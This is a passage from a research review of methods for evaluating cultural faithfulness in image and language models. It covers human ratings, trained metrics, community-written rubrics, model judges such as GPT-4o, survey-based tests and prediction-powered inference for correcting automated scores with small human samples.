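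For FLUX.1, this last score had a rank correlation of 0.42 with people's ratings of how similar the pictures were to real photographs, compared with 0.11 and 0.14 for two earlier methods of scoring cultural relevance. But comparing the picture with the object's name gave 0.38, so most of the gain came from naming the object.

Raters also said how likely they would be to find such an image in their country, which is closer to cultural representation. No automated score had a correlation above 0.28 with their answers, and comparing the picture with the name alone gave 0.24. With 300 objects, each correlation has a margin of error of roughly 0.1 in either direction, so the difference between 0.28 and 0.24 could be chance. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which answered the same question as the raters, reached between 0.17 and 0.27. The correlations may be low partly because of noise, since only three people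 judged each country's objects.

A metric that works for one image model may fail for another. For FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, correlations between the scores based on how the picture changes and people's similarity ratings had absolute values of 0.30 to 0.38. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the correlations were close to zero. Rege and colleagues think the older model contains too little knowledge for the method to work. A researcher who validated the scores on the newer models and then used them to track progress since the older one would have been misled.

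In *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling*, Chang and Chen (2026) trained a small vision-language model on the CulturalFrames ratings. From pairs of pictures for the same prompt, it learned to give the higher score to the one people preferred. They also gave it a fixed instruction to consider things such as family life, greetings and religious practice, and then tested it on pairs not used in training.

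| Metric | Picked the preferred picture | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 52.6% | 0.08 |
| PickScore | 68.0% | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 72.5% | 0.41 |
| VQAScore | 76.8% | 0.43 |
| Chang and Chen's model | 83.5% | 0.53 |

Guessing would give 50 percent, so CLIPScore did barely better than chance. The new model's lead is harder to interpret because, as Chang and Chen acknowledge, it had trained on this benchmark and the others had not. They also removed the roughly 9 percent of pairs with close human scores, where people are most likely to disagree. The result shows that a small model can learn a good deal from the right people's ratings, but not how well it would do on countries beyond the ten studied.

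### Have newer judges closed the gap?

On general image tasks, automated scores agree with human raters nearly as well as the raters agree with one another. *VIF-Bench* (2026) tests whether image models follow visual instructions when they combine several reference pictures. On 168 pictures, GPT-5's scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with human ratings, compared with 0.78 between humans. By the same rough calculation as before, that is about 85 percent of the highest attainable correlation. *ImagenWorld* (2026) also found that a model judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another on whether a picture fitted its prompt, but the judge was too lenient about visual defects such as unreadable text.

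The evidence for culture is mixed. In *When the Judge Acts*, Seo (2026) had model judges pick the best of several pictures for each of 300 cultural prompts, then compared their choices with human ratings the judges never saw. A judge with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) barely beat random choice and did worse than CLIP. It chose the first picture shown 49 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent expected by chance, and reordering the pictures changed its choice on 60 percent of prompts. A judge with 8 billion parameters had almost no order bias and beat CLIP.

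Seo also tried keeping only the choices that stayed the same after reordering. This helped a lot with the small judge, whose main fault was sensitivity to order. With the larger judge, the filter mostly removed good choices. A safeguard that works with one judge may therefore do harm when researchers switch to a better one.

Model judges do better when researchers define the question narrowly. In *Whose Values Are Generated?*, three models look for visible evidence of a value, such as a teacher leaning in to listen to a pupil as a sign of equality. Three models then check that the evidence is in the picture and fits a written definition, and the majority decides. On 60 pictures, their decisions matched human reviewers' 84.2 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.65. But applying a written definition of equality is a different task from deciding whether a wedding picture would look right to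 people who have such weddings.

Scores can also differ between cultures for reasons that are hard to identify. In *Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) evaluated 15 models' critiques of art from six traditions. Critiques of Western works consistently received higher scores. The models may know Western art better, the judge may mark critiques of it more generously, or both. Yu and colleagues also found that automated indicators and the judge's scores measured different constructs, so the two won't necessarily agree.

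The gap on cultural pictures has therefore narrowed, but none of these studies shows that it has closed. The 0.30 in CulturalFrames comes from GPT-4o, a 2024 model that newer ones have long surpassed. The obvious next test is to run today's best judge models on all the CulturalFrames pictures, including those the raters disagreed on.

### Survey scores for language models

Researchers often measure the cultural leanings of language models without human raters. They give a model questions from an international survey and use software to compare its answers with those of people in each country. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested three assumptions behind this method on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

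Automated scores can change with the format of the questions, although using them assumes that the results are stable. Researchers took 180 opinion questions with answers from people in 15 countries and changed only the format, either reversing the order of the answer options or asking for the full text of an answer instead of its number. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between national averages, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model could therefore seem closer to a different country just because the options were reversed.

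They also tested preferences indirectly, by having models evaluate job applicants whose cover letters GPT-4o had rewritten in pairs with opposite cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist. They then varied the rating scale, the role the model played, whether it compared the letters or rated each separately, and whether it had to give reasons. Across six cultural dimensions and these four kinds of change, 14 of 24 tests found a significant effect. The largest came from asking for reasons, which shifted preferences between long-term and short-term orientation by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1.

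Some of these changes are substantive. A hiring manager and a career coach might reasonably prefer different letters, and people judge differently when they have to explain themselves. Reversing the answer options leaves the meaning of the question unchanged, so a different result there is stronger evidence that the method is unreliable.

It may also be wrong to assume that a model's match with a culture on a few issues predicts its match on others. Khan and colleagues used psychologist Geert Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, which include individualism and attitudes to authority. They had the models answer his survey as people from 65 countries, then grouped the countries by all six dimensions and again by every smaller set. Groupings based on only one or two dimensions matched the full grouping little better than chance.

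The same was true of the real survey data, so the weakness comes partly from using a few dimensions to represent a culture, whether people or models answer the questions. The result for the models is also harder to interpret because each model simulated only 13 of the countries, so differences between models could look like differences between countries.

The third assumption is that prompts can steer a model toward a culture's views. Khan and colleagues told the models to answer as people from each of the 15 countries would. The models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from human answers as the countries' answers were from one another. Using software to optimize the prompt on real answers cut this to 1.94 times, which means that another country's answers were still, on average, closer to a country's own than the model's were.

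Some of that distance may come from the format. A national average often falls between two options, while a model has to choose one, so even a model that always chose a country's most common answer would be some distance from that country's average. The large improvement from the optimized prompt also suggests that how well steering works depends heavily on how researchers do it.

Khan and colleagues' last experiment shows that a single answer option can change the result. Mazeika and colleagues had reported, using forced-choice questions, that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues also found a ranking when they compared 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. The model could still be biased, since it may have learned that neutrality is the acceptable answer.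 Comparing the two scales shows which way it leans when it has to choose and whether it expresses that leaning when it can abstain.

Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025), in *Break the Checkbox*, reached a similar conclusion about forced choices, using the World Values Survey and Hofstede's dimensions. Models matched human cultures more closely when they could answer freely, and reordering the options again produced inconsistent answers. Free answers are closer to how people use these models, but they have to be scored, and if a model does the scoring, the same doubts about model judges apply. The closer match also doesn't prove that free answers are a better measurement, because the scoring method could have produced it.

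Khan and colleagues allow that the three assumptions behind survey-based tests may hold in particular cases, and they recommend that researchers publish their plans in advance and try to disprove their own results. Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, go further and reject surveys for this purpose. They argue that survey answers often vary with class and education, while what a group regards as its own culture tends to be shared across classes and education levels.

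They also criticize many question-and-answer tests. One benchmark reuses the same questions for different countries, so it includes a question about what Chinese people eat at Thanksgiving. Others test facts that any model could have learned from the web, so most models score well. Branco and colleagues wrote guidelines for questions about what a group itself sees as distinctive, and built a test for one culture. The test separated models specially trained for that culture from otherwise similar ones better than existing designs did. This is useful evidence of validity, though the specialized models might also have an advantage if their training material resembled the test.

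*Whose Values Are Generated?* examines the pictures models generate instead of asking the models about their values. Across six image systems, switching the prompts from English to Chinese left the dominant value unchanged on all six of Hofstede's dimensions. These results look far more stable than the survey answers, but the researchers varied the prompts and kept the judging method the same. If the judging models tend to label pictures as showing equality or individualism, that bias would appear in every language and look like a stable property of the image systems.

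## Humans set the standard and machines apply it

If model judges do better on narrowly defined questions, people who know a culture could define the questions and leave the repetitive scoring to software. But the software applies whatever standard it is given, so if the raters from one country were unusually strict, or workshop participants forgot an important feature, every later score will contain the same mistake.

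People can provide ratings to train a metric, check descriptions that a model has written, or set criteria for a model judge to apply.

### A metric that learns from ratings

Bayramli and colleagues listed 50 landmarks, 50 items of clothing and 50 foods for each of ten countries, including Azerbaijan, Ethiopia and the United States. They generated pictures of each object with three image models and downloaded photographs of it through Bing. Three people from each country then scored 150 generated pictures each. They saw each picture beside three of the photographs and rated its similarity to them from 1 to 5, overall and in details such as shape or ingredients.

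The researchers used these ratings to train CultDiff-S, a metric that compares a generated picture with a photograph. It is a network with 86 million parameters that turns each image into a list of numbers. Training moves the lists for matching images closer together and the lists for mismatched images further apart. Two photographs match only if they show the same object. A generated picture matches its photographs only if raters gave it an average similarity score of at least 3.

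Training minimizes a penalty of w × d² for a matching pair and w × max(0, m − d)² for a mismatched one, where d is the distance between the two lists and m is the minimum distance that mismatched images should keep. The weight w is the human score rescaled to between 0 and 1, or 1 for pairs of photographs that nobody rated.

Because of the cut-off at 3, a small difference in ratings can reverse the direction of training. Suppose the rescaling turns a score of 1 into 0 and a score of 5 into 1. A picture that averages 3 over four questions then has a weight of 0.5, and training pulls it toward the photographs. If the rater had given one point less on one question, the average would be 2.75, and training would push the picture away with a weight of 0.44. A picture that scores 1 on every question would have a weight of 0, so the network would learn nothing from the worst failures.

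Each picture's label also comes from only one rating on average. The three models each drew 1,500 objects, making 4,500 pictures, and the 30 raters scored 4,500 pictures between them. The study's low kappas therefore can't show how reliable the labels are.

Bayramli and colleagues tested CultDiff-S on objects that they had left out of the training. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.18 with the human scores. The correlation was −0.14 for LPIPS, an older metric that compares a neural network's representations of two images, −0.11 for FID, and 0.05 for SSIM, which compares brightness, contrast and structure. (Lower LPIPS and FID scores mean greater similarity, so negative correlations are expected.) CultDiff-S had the strongest correlation, but the test used about 900 generated pictures, so each correlation has a margin of error of roughly 0.07. FID was also a weak baseline, because it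 compares whole sets of images and the researchers used it on single pairs. They don't report a result for the same network before training, which would have shown how much the ratings contributed.

A model can learn something useful from labels on which people barely agree, as long as the errors are random. One rater's careless 2 and another's careless 4 push its predictions in opposite directions, and over thousands of examples the model can still learn what the ratings have in common. A trained metric can therefore be more accurate than the individual labels it learned from.

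The test ratings are just as noisy, which makes the correlation of 0.18 hard to judge. If a single rating had a reliability of 0.1, even a perfect metric could reach a correlation of only about 0.32, and 0.18 would be a respectable result. If the reliability were 0.38, as in CulturalFrames, the ceiling would be 0.62 and 0.18 would be poor. Having several people rate each test picture would have shown which reliability is closer to the truth, even if the training pictures had one rating each.

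Errors that all the raters from a country share won't cancel out. China often ranked near the bottom for similarity, which surprised the researchers. The image models may be bad at depicting Chinese food and clothing, but the three Chinese raters may also have been strict, or the photographs may have been poor examples. The labels would look the same in each case, and the network could learn that generated pictures of Chinese objects rarely match real ones. In CULTIVate, which tests social activities instead of objects, the image models did well on China.

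### Descriptions that people check

Malakouti and colleagues built CULTIVate from 576 activities, such as greetings, dances, meals and funerals, across 16 countries. GPT-4o extracted the activities from Cultural Atlas and Wikipedia, and six image models generated more than 19,000 pictures of them. Many activities have several correct versions, so a single photograph would be a poor standard. For example, a family in Iran might eat at a table or on the floor around a *sofreh*, the cloth that holds the food.

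The standard is a list of short descriptions of what a picture might contain. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each propose up to ten descriptions for each of five aspects: background, clothing, objects, interactions and layout. GPT-4o then removes duplicates and errors. To score a picture, a smaller vision-language model, usually InternVL3, describes what it sees for the same five aspects, without judging whether the picture is faithful to the culture. Other software then compares the two lists and counts descriptions as a match if their meanings are similar enough.

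Malakouti and colleagues compute four kinds of score:

- Alignment is the share of the expected descriptions that match something in the picture.
- Hallucination is the share of the picture's own descriptions that match nothing on the expected list.
- Exaggeration starts from stereotypes that a language model lists for the country, such as the Eiffel Tower and baguettes for France. Software measures how strongly each one appears in the picture compared with real photographs, and takes the largest excess.
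- Diversity covers how evenly the expected descriptions appear across a set of pictures, and how many more of them ten pictures cover than one.

The overall faithfulness score, FAITH, is the average of alignment, 1 minus hallucination, and 1 minus exaggeration. It leaves out diversity. For countries in the Global North, the model Qwen-Image had an alignment score of 0.36, a hallucination score of 0.51 and an exaggeration score of 0.06, so its faithfulness score was (0.36 + 0.49 + 0.94) / 3, or 0.60.

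In this design, people check the descriptions. Raters in seven countries marked about 90 percent of them as correct, ranging from 85 percent in Iran to 92 percent in Brazil. Only 26 of 378 raters reported that something was missing, but this is limited evidence that the descriptions were complete, because people notice a wrong item on a list more easily than a missing one.

Omissions from the list matter because the hallucination score treats anything not on it as an error. If the list for an Iranian meal mentioned only tables, a picture of a family around a *sofreh* would lose points both for lacking a table and for including the cloth. Even the best-scoring image model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, had hallucination scores of 0.46 for the Global North and 0.50 for the Global South. The score probably counts many harmless details that nobody thought to list, because it is hard to believe that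 half of what the model drew was culturally wrong.

To test the scores, Malakouti and colleagues collected 398 forms in 11 countries. Two people completed each form for the same image. The main question was how well the image showed the activity in the rater's own country.

| Scoring method | Rank correlation with raters |
|---|---|
| ImageReward | −0.08 |
| VQAScore | 0.14 |
| PickScore | 0.15 |
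| InternVL3, asked directly | 0.20 |
| FAITH, using InternVL3 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 0.48 |
| One human rater with another | 0.58 |

Using the lists more than doubled InternVL3's correlation with the raters and raised that of Qwen2.5-VL, another small model, from 0.10 to 0.42. But GPT-4o, which had helped write the lists, did just as well without one. Some of the gain may therefore come from passing a stronger model's knowledge to a weaker one, so it isn't evidence that the human checks made the metric better. The lists are still useful, since the weaker model is cheap to run and the list shows which details lowered a picture's score.

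Alignment contributed most of the correlation, reaching 0.41 on its own. Adding hallucination raised the correlation to 0.44, and adding exaggeration as well raised it to 0.47. The raters also scored how exaggerated and how incorrect each image was, but not how diverse the sets were, so the diversity scores have no comparable support from human ratings.

The exaggeration score relies on CLIPScore, which may bias it. For each activity, the researchers found 20 photographs through Google and kept the five with the highest CLIPScore as examples of reality. But they also found that CLIPScore barely correlated with the raters' faithfulness scores, and that metrics of this kind tend to give exaggerated images higher scores. For an Indonesian version of rock-paper-scissors called "elephant ant man", a picture containing actual elephants got the higher CLIPScore. If the more stereotyped photographs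 also scored higher, the baseline would be too high and the software would miss some of the exaggeration.

The human checks are most valuable for interpreting the gap between the Global North and the Global South. All six image models scored better on the Global North; Gemini's alignment, for example, was 0.40 against 0.35. The language models probably didn't cause this gap alone by writing worse descriptions for the Global South. People marked about 92 percent of the descriptions correct in Nigeria, India and Brazil, slightly more than in France or the United States. The raters who scored the images directly also gave higher faithfulness scores to the Global North. However, Iran's list was worse than the others, and any list may have gaps.

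### One drum, from workshop to rubric

In CULTIVate, models generate the criteria and people check them, whereas Johnson and colleagues had members of the depicted communities supply the criteria. They studied six objects: a guide cane and a braille notetaker with blind and low-vision people in the UK; a saree and a racing boat with residents of Kerala; and a board game and a mridangam (a drum) with residents of Tamil Nadu.

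Five people took part in the mridangam workshop, a two-hour video call led by a researcher from Tamil Nadu. They looked at 16 generated images of the drum and imagined that a company wanted pictures for a tourism advertisement. They individually rated each image as suitable, in need of improvement or unsuitable, then discussed their reasons. Participants pointed out, for instance, that the leather straps along the body are essential for tuning the drum. They also searched online for varieties missing from the images.

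The researchers separated the visible features that people mentioned from their reasons for caring about them. They kept the features that participants agreed were essential and wrote nine criteria:

- The drum must not look like another percussion instrument, such as a tabla. It must be a long barrel that tapers toward two heads of slightly different sizes, with a jackwood body and no intricate patterns.
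- The heads must be goat, cow or buffalo skin. Each needs a raised black disc in the middle, with a smaller disc on the smaller head, and tight leather straps must connect the two heads.
- The drum must lie horizontally.

A picture counts as culturally appropriate only if it meets all nine criteria. This is a demanding rule. If a picture had a 90 percent chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, it would have only a 39 percent chance of meeting them all.

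Johnson and colleagues compared the rubric's verdicts with those of the workshop participants. For the drum, the verdicts matched on 88 percent of the pictures. The majority of participants rejected 14 of the 16 pictures and accepted the other two, while all 16 failed the rubric. The match rate shows very little, because rejecting every picture automatically would have produced the same rate.

The rubrics for the other three Indian objects were also stricter than the participants. Participants accepted half of the saree pictures, while 31 percent met the rubric. The gap is partly because the researchers counted "needs improvement" as acceptance. The comparison also reuses the pictures that inspired the criteria, as Johnson and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't show how well the rubrics would work with new pictures and participants.

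The researchers then had each of five image models make ten new pictures of every object, and the researcher who had led the relevant workshop scored them by hand. Five of the 50 drums passed, all of them from GPT Image-1. That model failed mostly because of decorative patterns on the body, while the other four never drew the black discs. These details are more useful to a developer than a single score because they show what to fix.

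Some images may have failed the rubric because the models followed their prompts. The Stable Diffusion and Flux models barely recognized the Indian names, so the researchers gave them longer prompts that DALL·E 3 had written. One example prompt describes a saree "neatly folded on a rustic wooden table", although the rubric requires the picture to show the pleats and drape. Another, for the racing boat, includes intricate carvings, while the rubric requires a plain wooden bow, and none of the boat images passed.

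The researchers adapted the workshops for blind and low-vision participants, who heard a description of each picture and could discuss it with a partner of their choice, usually a sighted friend or relative. Participants disagreed about whether a guide cane with red reflective tape was a good representation, so the researchers left red tape out of the rubric. The omission makes the rubric easier to apply, but later users cannot tell from its scores that participants disagreed. Johnson and colleagues warn that dropping contested criteria can reproduce the dominant view within a community.

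### What a model writes instead

For comparison, Johnson and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write its own rubric for each object. Its mridangam rubric left out the black discs, which give the drum its tone, and allowed minimal decorative carvings. Its braille notetaker rubric required a screen, which is of no use to a blind person. Its guide cane rubric required a red band, although participants explained that red tape often means the user is both deaf and blind.

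The saree rubric was much better, and its main mistake was allowing silk as well as cotton. A model's draft may therefore be a reasonable start for some objects and badly misleading for others. However, the comparison was qualitative, and the team that did the comparison had also written the community rubrics. A stronger test would be to show new pictures to new participants and check which rubric better predicted their judgements.

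Someone can also know the facts about an object without knowing how a community wants others to see it. Braille notetakers can have an ordinary keyboard or a braille one. Blind workshop participants preferred pictures with a braille keyboard, which emphasizes reading and writing by touch. The final rubric accepts both, so the score doesn't reflect this preference.

A rubric can also lose meaning when somebody else applies it. A second researcher, who had not worked with the participants, scored the same 50 pictures of each object. The two researchers' final verdicts matched on 64 percent of the guide cane pictures, 88 percent of the notetaker pictures and at least 92 percent of the pictures of each of the other objects.

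Some disagreements came from careless wording. The cane rubric requires "sections that are a white color", and one researcher took the plural to mean at least two. Other disagreements came from what the workshop leader remembered. The saree must not have "heavy embellishments", and the leader knew that participants didn't object to a decorated border, but the second researcher took the phrase to rule out all embellishment. The two agreed on only 58 percent of the pictures for this criterion. Their final verdicts on the sarees still matched 94 percent of the time, because most of the pictures failed another criterion.

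### Why lopsided data flatter a judge

Johnson and colleagues next gave the community rubrics to GPT-4o and compared its verdicts with those of the workshop leaders. Overall agreement was between 78 and 88 percent, which is less encouraging when compared with the agreement a judge would reach by rejecting every picture.

| Object | Passed by researcher | GPT-4o's agreement with researcher | Agreement from rejecting everything |
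|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi (board game) | 18% | 78% | 82% |
| Mridangam (drum) | 10% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam (racing boat) | 0% | 83% | 100% |

The cane is the only object for which GPT-4o clearly does better than rejecting every picture. It still judged the drums far better than guessing would, accepting 76 percent of those the researcher had passed and rejecting 85 percent of those the researcher had failed. But there were nine times as many bad drums as good ones, so even a small error rate on the bad ones led to many wrong approvals. The researcher had rejected nearly two-thirds of the 10 or 11 drums that GPT-4o typically approved, so anyone relying on it to choose a drum picture for a textbook would usually pick a bad one.

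The figures for single criteria need the same care. Agreement was 98 percent on whether a cane has white sections and 46 percent on whether a drum's heads are made of the right skin, but these percentages alone don't show that the judge is much better at assessing color than material. The kappas in the table below are calculated from the study's rounded figures.

| Criterion | Passed by researcher | Passed by GPT-4o | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
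|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cane has white sections | 100% | 98% | 98% | 0.00 |
| Drum lies horizontally | 36% | 40% | 88% | 0.75 |
| Drum has the right barrel shape | 24% | 36% | 88% | 0.72 |
| Drum has a black disc on both heads | 20% | 67% | 53% | 0.22 |
| Drum's heads are animal skin | 26% | 74% | 46% | 0.12 |
| Drum has no intricate patterns | 34% | 86% | 44% | 0.09 |
| Drum has leather straps between the heads | 32% | 88% | 39% | 0.04 |

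Every cane had white sections, so the judge could only go wrong by rejecting a good cane, and one that always answered yes would have scored 100 percent. These 50 pictures therefore can't test whether GPT-4o would notice a cane with no white on it, and the kappa of zero doesn't prove that it can't recognize white. The results for the drum's position and shape are much better evidence of skill, because the pictures included plenty of passes and failures and the judge could usually tell them apart.

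The low figures for the drum have several causes. Nobody can reliably tell goat skin from a synthetic head in a picture, so that criterion may be unsuitable for images. The straps are visible, but GPT-4o reported them in most of the pictures where the researcher found them missing or wrong. It also caught only 18 percent of the drums with forbidden patterns. These patterns were GPT Image-1's most common fault, so GPT-4o is especially likely to miss the mistakes of the best image model.

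For the board game, the judge was too strict instead. It approved only 22 percent of the boards that the researcher had passed, largely because it rejected most of the playing pieces that the researcher had accepted as shells or seeds. Since a picture must meet every criterion, one misapplied criterion could make a good board fail. GPT Image-1 drew eight good boards out of ten. If the judge's error rates were the same for every image model, it would approve about two of those ten boards and about one in ten from a model that drew no good boards, so the largest difference between the image models would almost disappear.

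Agreement can also fall sharply without any change in the judge. With 18 percent of the boards passing, GPT-4o agreed with the researcher 78 percent of the time. If image models improved until 80 percent of boards deserved to pass, the same error rates would give an agreement of about 36 percent. Researchers who validate a judge on mostly bad pictures therefore need to test it again once the pictures get better. Newer judges than GPT-4o may well make fewer mistakes, but lopsided data would inflate their agreement rates in the same way. Researchers can address this by testing each criterion on a similar number of passes and failures, and reporting how often the judge correctly identifies each.

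### Expert criteria for text answers

OpenAI divided the work the same way for language models in IndQA, a benchmark of questions about Indian culture that it released in November 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA*, each item has a question in an Indian language, an English translation, an ideal answer and criteria that experts wrote for that question. Each criterion has a point value based on its importance. A model grader checks which criteria an answer meets and adds up the points.

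A weighted rubric lets an answer earn partial credit, which the pictures in the study by Johnson and colleagues could not. If the criteria are worth 5, 3 and 2 points, an answer that misses the second gets 7 out of 10. Somebody has to choose the weights, and the machine then applies them to every answer it grades. In a rubric for the Hindu wedding, for example, one expert might decide whether the fire is worth 5 points or 1.

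MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Unveils IndQA to Test AI Reasoning in Indian Languages* reports that 261 experts in India, including journalists, linguists and scholars, helped build the IndQA benchmark. OpenAI tested the draft questions on its strongest models, including GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-4.5, and kept only those that most of the models failed to answer acceptably. This keeps the test hard enough to show progress but makes comparisons with other companies' models unfair, because the questions target weaknesses in OpenAI's models. OpenAI also cautions against ranking languages by their scores, since each language has different questions.

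Keeping only the questions that models fail may also increase the share of questions with faulty rubrics. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 draft questions have a faulty criterion that makes the grader reject good answers, and that the models fail 30 percent of the other 900. The filter would keep 270 sound questions and all 100 faulty ones, raising the faulty share from 10 to 27 percent. The models would then seem to know less about India than they do. The main protection is careful review of the criteria, and AI Spectrum India's *OpenAI Launches IndQA* describes peer review and repeated refinement.

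If a custom differs between north and south India, an expert from one may write a criterion that fails a correct answer from the other. Answers collected by region would reveal the problem. *Common to Whom?* (2026) collects them for INDICA, a benchmark of everyday cultural knowledge on subjects such as food, festivals and traffic. It surveys people in five regions, looks for a consensus within each region and then checks which answers the regions share. An expert can still explain a subtlety that a survey would miss.

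*Beyond the Rubric* describes criteria that failed outside the setting they were written for. Its researchers were working on a sexual and reproductive health chatbot for an underserved community in India, and evaluated it with HealthBench, another OpenAI benchmark with rubrics and an automated grader. The grader's scores were consistently low across 330 conversations, but trained annotators and public health experts then read the responses and found many of them better than the scores implied. The researchers attribute the problem to benchmarks designed around Western norms. A more capable grader can't correct for a rubric with the wrong criteria. IndQA should be less vulnerable to designing around Western norms because its experts live in India.

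IndQA has not become a common standard for Indian AI. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that India's major developers had not widely adopted any benchmark for Indian languages. These developers report results on mostly different tests, which makes their models hard to compare.

### Who should write and who should apply

The evidence doesn't support a simple rule that people should write criteria and machines should apply them. GPT-4o was a poor judge of drum straps, but it agreed with the workshop leader about guide canes 84 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for the second researcher. Like the model, a person who wasn't at the workshop has only the written criteria to go on. Johnson and colleagues suggest rewording criteria until human readers agree on them, and expect this would help model judges too.

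Mistakes are much easier to find and fix in written criteria than in a metric trained on ratings. Changing "sections" to "at least one section" takes a minute, and the machine can then score every cane again. If strict raters' scores have led CultDiff-S to give every image of Chinese food a low score, nobody can discover that by reading the metric. Somebody would have to suspect the problem, collect new ratings and retrain the network.

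The effort of writing the criteria is harder to reduce. Johnson and colleagues used five people and two hours to cover one drum, and they acknowledge that their method can't extend to the thousands of communities a general image model might depict. They propose asking communities to revise a model's draft instead of starting from nothing. This would probably catch the notetaker's screen, since any blind user could object to it. The missing black discs would be harder to catch, because nothing in the draft would remind a reader of them. Showing people some pictures before they see the draft would give them a chance to notice what is missing.

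## Correcting machine scores with a small human sample

Researchers can still use an automated judge that wrongly approves many pictures if they correct its overall score with people's ratings of a random sample of the pictures. This method works with any automated score, including one from a model that nobody can inspect. It saves more human work when the machine's scores follow the raters' more closely.

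### The estimate and its margin of error

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, gave the method its current name and a general theory. Their estimate of an average score is

θ = (1/N) Σ f(X̃ᵢ) − (1/n) Σ (f(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ)

Here f is the machine's score and Y is the human rating. The first term is the average machine score over a large set of N pictures. The second, called the rectifier, is the average gap between machine and human scores on n pictures that people also rated.

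Suppose a model judge approves 80 percent of 10,000 pictures, a score of 0.80. People then rate 300 of them, chosen at random. On those 300, the judge's score is 0.81 and the people's is 0.62, so the judge's score is 0.19 too high. The corrected estimate for the whole collection is 0.80 − 0.19 = 0.61. This is slightly lower than the raters' own 0.62 because the judge approved a slightly larger share of the 300 than of the whole collection, which suggests that the sample happened to contain a slightly larger share of good pictures.

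The margin of error depends on how much the gap varies from picture to picture. A 95 percent confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value 95 times in 100, and here it is

θ ± 1.96 × √(σ²_gap / n + σ²_f / N)

where σ²_gap is the variance of the gap and σ²_f is the variance of the machine's scores. Suppose that the judge and the raters both approved 180 of the 300 pictures, the judge alone approved 63, and the raters alone approved 6. The corrected estimate is then 0.61 ± 0.050, compared with 0.62 ± 0.055 from the raters alone. The judge alone gives 0.80 ± 0.008, which is by far the most precise figure and the only one that is badly wrong.

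(The formula treats the 300 and the 10,000 as separate sets. When the smaller comes out of the larger, as here, the difference is negligible. Survey statisticians have long known the same calculation as the difference estimator.)

Angelopoulos and colleagues make two assumptions about the data, though they don't assume that the machine is accurate. First, the pictures that people rate must come from the same population as the rest. If raters skip the pictures that confuse them, or a project finds raters for only six of its ten countries, the measured gap may not apply to the other pictures. Second, the machine must not have learned from the ratings used to correct it. A metric trained on those 300 ratings would match them unusually well, and its error would look too small. A project that trains its own metric, as Bayramli's group did with CultDiff-S, therefore needs fresh ratings for the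 correction.

An independent check, *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023), found that the method's confidence intervals captured the true value as often as they should, while those of an earlier correction method did so only under very strong assumptions.

### How much human work it saves

Subtracting the full gap can make an estimate worse. If a judge's scores have little to do with the raters', the subtraction mostly adds the judge's noise. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore introduced a weight, λ, for the machine's contribution. With Ȳ as the average human rating, the estimate becomes

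θ = Ȳ + λ × (machine's average on all pictures − machine's average on the rated pictures)

A weight of 0 ignores the machine, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. When the machine has scored a very large number of pictures, the variance of this estimate is

(σ²_Y − 2λ × cov(f, Y) + λ²σ²_f) / n

where σ²_Y is the variance of the human ratings and cov(f, Y), the covariance, measures how far the two scores vary together. The variance is smallest when λ = cov(f, Y) / σ²_f, and it then equals σ²_Y (1 − ρ²) / n, where ρ is the correlation between machine and human scores. Human ratings alone have a variance of σ²_Y / n. With the best weight, n human labels are therefore as informative as n / (1 − ρ²) labels would be without the machine.

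In the example, the correlation is 0.51 and the best weight is about 0.64. The estimate becomes 0.614, and the 300 labels give as much precision as about 400 would without the machine scores.

| Correlation with raters | Gain | What 300 human labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 11% | 332 |
| 0.50 | 33% | 400 |
| 0.71 | about twofold | about 600 |
| 0.90 | more than fivefold | 1,579 |

The correlation of 0.31 is the highest any automated metric reached for prompt and cultural match in CulturalFrames. At that level, the choice of weight matters a great deal. With the approval rates in the example, subtracting the full gap would make the estimate only about as precise as one from 256 human labels alone. The researchers have 300, so they would do better to ignore the machine scores.

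The gain of 11 percent is approximate because the formula uses an ordinary (Pearson) correlation and 0.31 is a rank correlation. The 0.31 also comes from pooled pictures by four image models. A developer who wants the average score of one model needs the correlation among that model's own pictures. That correlation could well be lower, because the pooled figure partly reflects the metric's ability to tell good models from bad ones.

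Disagreement among raters also limits the gain. With single ratings as unreliable as those in CulturalFrames (0.38), even a perfect metric can't bring more than a factor of 1 / (1 − 0.38), or about 1.61, which is a gain of 61 percent.

Adding more machine scores doesn't solve this problem. *The RAT* (2026), which evaluates systems that look up documents before answering, started with 200 human-labelled examples and then added as many as 5,000 labelled by GPT-4o mini. The model marked many wrong answers as correct, and even thousands of its labels could not replace a modest number of human ones.

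### Why a judge may only double the human sample

In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) asked how much human labelling any unbiased correction could save when verdicts are simply right or wrong. They first proved that, with random sampling, no method that treats the judge as a black box can beat the optimally weighted estimate above, so the gain is at most 1 / (1 − ρ²).

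Their main theorem shows that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with the true verdict at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task. Under these conditions, the judge can at most double the value of the human labels, however many outputs it scores.

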